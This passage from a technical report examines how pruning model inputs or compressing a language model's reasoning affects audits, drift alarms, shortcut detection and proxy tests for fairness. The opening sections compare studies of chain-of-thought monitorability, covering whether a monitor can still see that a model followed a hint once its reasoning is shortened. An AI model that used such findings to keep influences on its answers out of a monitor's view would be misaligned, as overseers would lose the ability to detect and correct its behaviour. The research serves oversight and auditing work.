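Reasoning can also get a higher grade for coverage even if the answer does not depend on it. The researchers tested for this dependence by looking for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. Such passages appeared in 41.9% of the original model's texts, 37.4% after compression and up to 41.9% after recovery. The rise after recovery is encouraging, but the margins of error are about seven points either way, so the differences could be due to chance.

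### How the two studies fit together

Anwar and colleagues found that monitorability fell on all three tests, while Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that it mostly remained. Much of the difference comes from what the monitor had to find in each study.

| Measure | What the reasoning must provide | Result after cutting about two-thirds of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Help in predicting answers to similar questions | Fell in most settings, but rose in one |
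| Monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Evidence that one hint influenced the answer | Little change for users' views, but a clear loss for medical hints with the shortest target |
| Monitorability, Anwar and colleagues | All the reasoning behind the answer, in readable form | Fell by 0.31 out of 4 on GPQA-Diamond |

A single sentence can reveal that a user's opinion affected an answer, so this evidence can remain even when the reasoning is shortened a lot. Coverage falls whenever a necessary step is missing, even if that step is unrelated to misconduct. The model that skipped nine of the ten options would score lower on coverage, but a monitor could still detect that it followed a hint if the model mentioned the hint.

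The degree of compression also mattered in both studies. In GPT-OSS-120B, monitorability on GPQA-Diamond fell by 0.18 after a 54% cut and by 0.31 after a 66% cut. In the smaller models, the medical hints became much harder to detect only with the shortest target. The scales differ, so these losses are not directly comparable, and neither study establishes a safe percentage to cut.

Inconsistent answers don't lower either monitorability score. A model could write complete, readable reasoning for one patient, mention every influence on its answer, then give a different answer when asked again. An auditor who wants to predict a model's decisions therefore needs to repeat questions as well as read the reasoning. For a model trained on text pruned by attribution scores, the auditor would also have to test whether hints remain visible, because a model that learned to copy a scorer's omissions may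 keep different words from one that chooses its own.

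## What audits and monitors can still detect

Pruning inputs does little to hinder an audit of outcomes, because the auditor compares a model's decisions, not its inputs. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to detect fraud in childcare allowances. The institute could not run the algorithm or see any of its inputs, and had only counts of correct and incorrect decisions about men and women. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that the institute's analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

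### Outcome audits on reduced data

Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models. One predicted whether people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years, and the other predicted whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. The researchers removed inputs from the auditor's data in order of their Shapley scores, weakest first, while the models kept using every input.

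Missing inputs can change the comparison between groups if the auditor has to run the model on the reduced data, but not if the organisation hands over the model's own predictions. When the auditor ran the model, the estimated gap between racial groups became unreliable once five to seven weak inputs were missing from the parole data, or two or three of the 19 from the insurance data. Large gaps tended to look smaller than they were. Zaccour and colleagues write that removing most inputs leaves such estimates unaffected, but their results support this only when the auditor receives the model's predictions. Their measure of reliability is strict, though, and an auditor who measures a gap of 15 points when the true gap is 20 will still conclude that there is a problem.

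A bank avoids this difficulty if it retrains the model after pruning, because the new model needs only the remaining inputs. But an auditor who has only those inputs cannot run the original model, so they cannot tell whether pruning widened the gap unless the bank saved the original model's predictions.

### When group labels are missing

The group label is the one column an outcome audit must have. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for a loan, and the bank refuses 150 women (30%) and 100 men (20%). If 60 of the refused women did not state their sex, the auditor sees 90 refusals among 440 women, or 20.5%, and the measured gap shrinks from ten percentage points to about half a point.

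Tomar (2025) notes in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that New York City requires published bias audits of hiring software to give the number of people whose group is unknown. In the loan example, that number would be 60 out of 1,000, which looks harmless even though the missing data hides nearly the whole gap. The auditor would also need to know how many of those 60 people the bank had refused.

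Tomar tested whether missing labels change the remedy that an audit recommends. Each simulated audit compared a plain model with four methods of reducing differences between groups and chose one by a fixed rule. Hiding some or all of the labels from those methods changed the choice in 37.3% of comparisons. But rerunning the audit with all the labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%, partly because each rerun also drew different records.

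With no labels, the choice changed in 60.2% of comparisons. This figure is misleading because two of the methods then produce the same model as the plain one. Counting identical models once lowers it to 43.7%. The results show how much an audit can vary by chance, so an auditor who finds a wider gap after pruning should compare it with the difference between two unpruned models trained from different seeds. They do not show that an auditor can manage without labels, because Tomar always kept the labels for measuring the gaps.

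### An alarm that compares rankings

An attribution alarm loses more than an outcome audit does, since it can only watch inputs that the model still receives. Amazon's SageMaker service compares the live and training rankings with a formula called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* sets out:

NDCG = DCG ÷ iDCG

DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) ÷ log₂(i + 1)

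iDCG = Σ a(fᵢ) ÷ log₂(i + 1)

Here fᵢ is the input in position *i* of the training ranking, f′ᵢ is the input in position *i* of the live ranking, and a(f) is an input's attribution score in the training data. Dividing by log₂(i + 1) gives the first four positions weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. An NDCG of 1 means the two rankings match, and the service raises an alert when the score is below 0.90. AWS closed this monitoring service to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers can still use it.

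Suppose the loan model uses four inputs, and the bank accidentally removes the question about employment length from its application form. The flag for missing employment length then equals 1 for every applicant instead of for one in ten.

| Input | Training score | Training rank | Live score | Live rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Annual income | 0.30 | 2 | 0.30 | 3 |
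| Loan amount | 0.20 | 3 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Employment length missing | 0.09 | 4 | 0.45 | 1 |

iDCG = 0.40 + (0.30 × 0.63) + (0.20 × 0.50) + (0.09 × 0.43) = 0.73

DCG = 0.09 + (0.40 × 0.63) + (0.30 × 0.50) + (0.20 × 0.43) = 0.58

The NDCG is 0.58 ÷ 0.73 = 0.79, so the service raises an alert.

Now suppose the bank had pruned the flag because it had the lowest training score. The formula then has three inputs, in the same order in both rankings, so the NDCG is 1. A change in the flag can then raise an alert only if the remaining inputs change too.

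The alarm was not very sensitive to the flag even before pruning. If employment length were missing for 80% of applicants, the flag's average score would be 0.37, ranking it second. The NDCG would be 0.95, which would not trigger an alert. To trigger one, the flag has to rank above the credit score, which happens only when employment length is missing for more than 87.5% of applicants.

The bank could watch the discarded column with a simpler alarm that uses no attribution scores. The service described in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* also checks for missing values and for changes in how often each value occurs. These checks detected the change when a financial institution made age optional on its loan form. But the service captures only the data that an organisation sends to its model, so the bank would have to log a pruned column separately. The flag's jump from 10% to 100% would be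 obvious in that log.

A change in a discarded input can still matter. After the bank drops income and retrains, the model uses low debt payments partly as a proxy for high income. If lenders begin to offer longer loans with smaller monthly payments, debt payments fall without a rise in income, and the model underestimates risk. A monitor that tracks only debt payments may detect the fall, but it needs the discarded income column to show that the link between income and debt payments has changed.

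### Whether people notice a fault nobody has described

Explanations can also fail to reveal a shortcut that is still among the model's inputs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of training images. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to images from other classes switched its prediction to the shortcut's class for more than 85% of them, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%.

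Attribution maps of the faulty networks highlighted tags and stripes when the researchers knew the shortcut and looked at images that contained it. The maps worked less well for blur. Some maps also highlighted a shortcut in networks that did not rely on it, which could lead an auditor to reject a sound model.

An auditor who does not know about the shortcut may have only images without it. On such images, the maps did not reliably distinguish faulty networks from normal ones. This is partly unavoidable, since a map cannot highlight a hospital tag on an X-ray that has no tag.

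Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. To help them decide, participants saw attribution maps, the most influential training images, or scores for how much the model relied on a named concept. A control condition showed only the model's predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

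None of the explanations helped people who had received no warning. Among people who had received one, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible shortcuts.

The networks in this study were not pruned, but the results suggest that pruning could either help or harm detection. An auditor with a list of ten named inputs can check each one as a possible shortcut, which makes an unknown shortcut more like a known one. There is no such list when the auditor is looking at 51 scattered pixels that differ for each image. Retraining can also make the model rely on a different shortcut, so a warning based on the original model may be out of date.

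*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a common way to compare different types. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people studied a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. In one, the classifier had been trained on a biased set of husky and wolf photographs. Uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than no explanation at all. An auditor may therefore be better off with no attribution list than with one full of inputs that mean nothing to a reader.

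Software can now do some of the searching for shortcuts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method that extracts the moments in a recording that explain a classifier's decision. Several audio-language models describe these moments in words, and a language model looks for recurring themes. The method reliably found shortcuts in controlled datasets, such as the use of laughter to recognise applause, without anyone naming the shortcut first. It depends on sounds that a caption can describe. Scattered fragments, like the pixels that survive image pruning, would probably be much harder to put into words.

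For text, *UNMASK* (2026) tests suspected shortcuts on cases where the cue and the correct label disagree. Suppose the word "Oscar" appears mostly in positive film reviews. If a classifier labels as positive 30% of the negative reviews that contain the word, but only 8% of those that don't, the word is a likely shortcut. The method then changes the text to check whether the cue causes the prediction. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.

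### Finding proxies for a deleted column

When a company deletes the column for sex and retrains, the model may rely on proxies for sex, and sex itself will not appear in any list of attributions. Auditors can look for this influence in several ways, but all of them need data on people's sex, or an estimate of it, from outside the model.

One method changes the other columns until they no longer reveal the deleted one. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, adjust each column so that its values have the same distribution in every group, changing them as little as possible. If debt payments average 22% of income for women and 18% for men, with the same spread, the method subtracts two points from each woman's figure and adds two to each man's. The auditor does this for every column and runs the unchanged model on the adjusted data. The loss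 of accuracy measures the influence of sex, including through proxies. For an inaccurate model, the auditor can instead count how many decisions change.

Adler and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which the second column was twice the first and the third was the negative of the first. A decision tree used only the first column. An earlier method that measures direct influence found none for the other two, while theirs gave all three almost the same score. But their method adjusts one column at a time, so two columns that reveal a person's sex only in combination can still reveal it after the adjustment.

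Auditors can also examine what would have to change for a person to get a better decision. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) take each person with an unfavourable prediction and generate 100 altered profiles that would receive a favourable one. A second classifier, trained to predict sex, then labels each profile. If it classifies 80 of the 100 altered versions of a woman's profile as male, her score is 80%. A much higher average score for women than for men is a warning sign of bias.

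The researchers applied this to census data on income. They removed sex, age, race and marital status, along with every column that had a correlation above 0.35 with any of these. A classifier could still guess sex from the six remaining columns with an AUC of about 0.8. It ranked a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The scores are harder to interpret. For a logistic regression on the six columns, the difference between women's and men's scores was 40 points with one way of generating profiles and 8 points with another. For a neural network, it was about 90 points with both. A high score also does not prove discrimination. If longer working hours lead to higher income and men in the data work longer hours, the accepted profiles will look more male even if the model uses hours correctly. Cornacchia and colleagues'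 scores give auditors a reason to investigate, but auditors still have to judge whether each input belongs in the decision.

A newer test screens the columns themselves. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, divides a column's values into regions and finds the one where members of a group are most common. The column counts as a proxy if their share in that region reaches a threshold:

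T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, 83% for a fifth, and 37% for 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would almost never flag a proxy for a small group.

Checking separate ranges of a column's values can reveal proxies that overall measures miss. In one simulation, a fifth of the population belonged to the group, but the share reached 86% within a narrow band of one column's values. The column's correlation with group membership was only 0.02 and its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, so an auditor who relied on either figure would have passed it.

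Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, leaves the choice of B to each organisation. The test examines one column at a time, so it could pass all six census columns that together reveal a person's sex. It also does not check whether a model uses a column, so an auditor would need one of the other methods to find out whether a flagged column affects decisions.

Evidence from mortgage lending shows why an auditor should keep the group label after a developer removes inputs. In *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, Atif and Giudici (September 2026) examined 446,902 applications from New York State. They trained four kinds of model without race, then used race only to compare the models' errors. For all four, the distribution of errors differed significantly between the two racial groups. The researchers then removed one input at a time and retrained the models. For each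 model, they report the five removals that changed fairness most, and the difference remained significant after each one.

Removing the loan's purpose from the inputs had the largest effect, but it is unclear whether this improved fairness. In the random forest, the fairness score improved from 0.67 to 0.75, while the test statistic for the difference between the groups rose from 19 to 41. Atif and Giudici warn that the score can mislead when one group is much smaller, as it was here. In their simulation, the score improved when they deliberately made predictions for the minority worse. With about 134,000 applications in the test data, even a small difference would be statistically significant, so the test shows that a disparity remained but not that it was large.

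### Safeguards for a pruned model

A search found no experiment that prunes a model's inputs by attribution and then measures how often auditors find a planted fault. Researchers could adapt Adebayo and colleagues' design by giving some auditors a pruned model and others an unpruned model with the same fault. If pruning lowered the detection rate from 50% to 35%, the experiment would need about 170 auditors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Until such a test is run, the case for any safeguard depends on the indirect evidence.

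The best-supported safeguard is to store group labels separately from the model's inputs, because outcome audits and proxy tests both depend on them. Other discarded columns have narrower uses: rerunning the original model, monitoring for changes that the new model's inputs don't capture, and checking what a remaining input is a proxy for.

A developer who prunes case by case should also record each mask. This takes little space, since a mask for 87 inputs fits in 11 bytes and a million such masks fit in 11 megabytes. But a mask can reveal a person's predicted class or a value the system removed, so it needs the same protection as the data.

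The audit should cover the retrained model, even if its accuracy matches the original's. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) shows that a new model can agree with the old one on every case an auditor checked and still treat a group very differently. If a group has 800 people and the auditor checks 400 at random, a company with a flexible enough model could change its decisions on the other 400 and move the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang were concerned with deliberate evasion, but retraining could also change unchecked decisions by accident.

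Auditors should also use a method that was not used to choose the inputs, because a clean SHAP ranking after pruning by SHAP is partly a result of the pruning. Adler and colleagues found only weak correlations between their audit's rankings and those from a standard feature-selection method on two real datasets. They expected this, because feature selection is meant to choose inputs for a future model, while an audit measures what influences an existing one. Their result shows that a second method can add information, but not that it will find more faults.

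Keeping extra data conflicts with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold or share only the data it needs. Zaccour and colleagues describe this principle as a stated goal of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The table shows that the conflict is smaller for some inspections than others.

| Inspection | Data to keep |
|---|---|
| Comparing refusal rates | Decisions and group labels, or only the totals for each group |
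| Comparing error rates | The same, plus repayment outcomes |
| Looking for proxies | The model's remaining inputs and group labels |
| Watching a discarded column | Running totals of its values |
| Comparing the original and pruned models | All the original inputs, or both models' saved predictions |

Running totals can replace many individual records. SageMaker's monitor, for example, can track an average by storing only a count and a sum. A bank could count applications and missing employment lengths each hour, then delete the answers. To check whether debt payments still indicate income, it could store the average income for each band of debt payments. But the bank has to choose these totals in advance, and cannot use them later to investigate a problem nobody expected.

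Group totals can also protect privacy and still support an outcome audit. Zaccour and colleagues added random noise to counts of correct and incorrect decisions to hide whether any particular person was in the data. The noise rarely misled the auditor, except when it was very strong or there were fewer than 5,000 records. Keeping a small sample of individual records is riskier. When the parole model's true gap was seven points against Black people, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and a quarter of samples of 500, showed a bias against white people instead. Artificial records that imitate the real ones were worse still because they consistently understated gaps.

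Full records are hardest to replace when an auditor wants to find the cause of a gap or test for a fault nobody anticipated. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give auditors the relevant data and addresses privacy when the results are published. Zaccour and colleagues suggest this approach for other sectors. For a pruned loan model, a bank could keep the original inputs under restricted access until an auditor has compared the old and new models, then delete most of those inputs and keep the group labels, decisions and running totals. A fault that appeared only after the deletion would be harder to trace, so the bank would need to base the retention period on how long loan problems take to appear.
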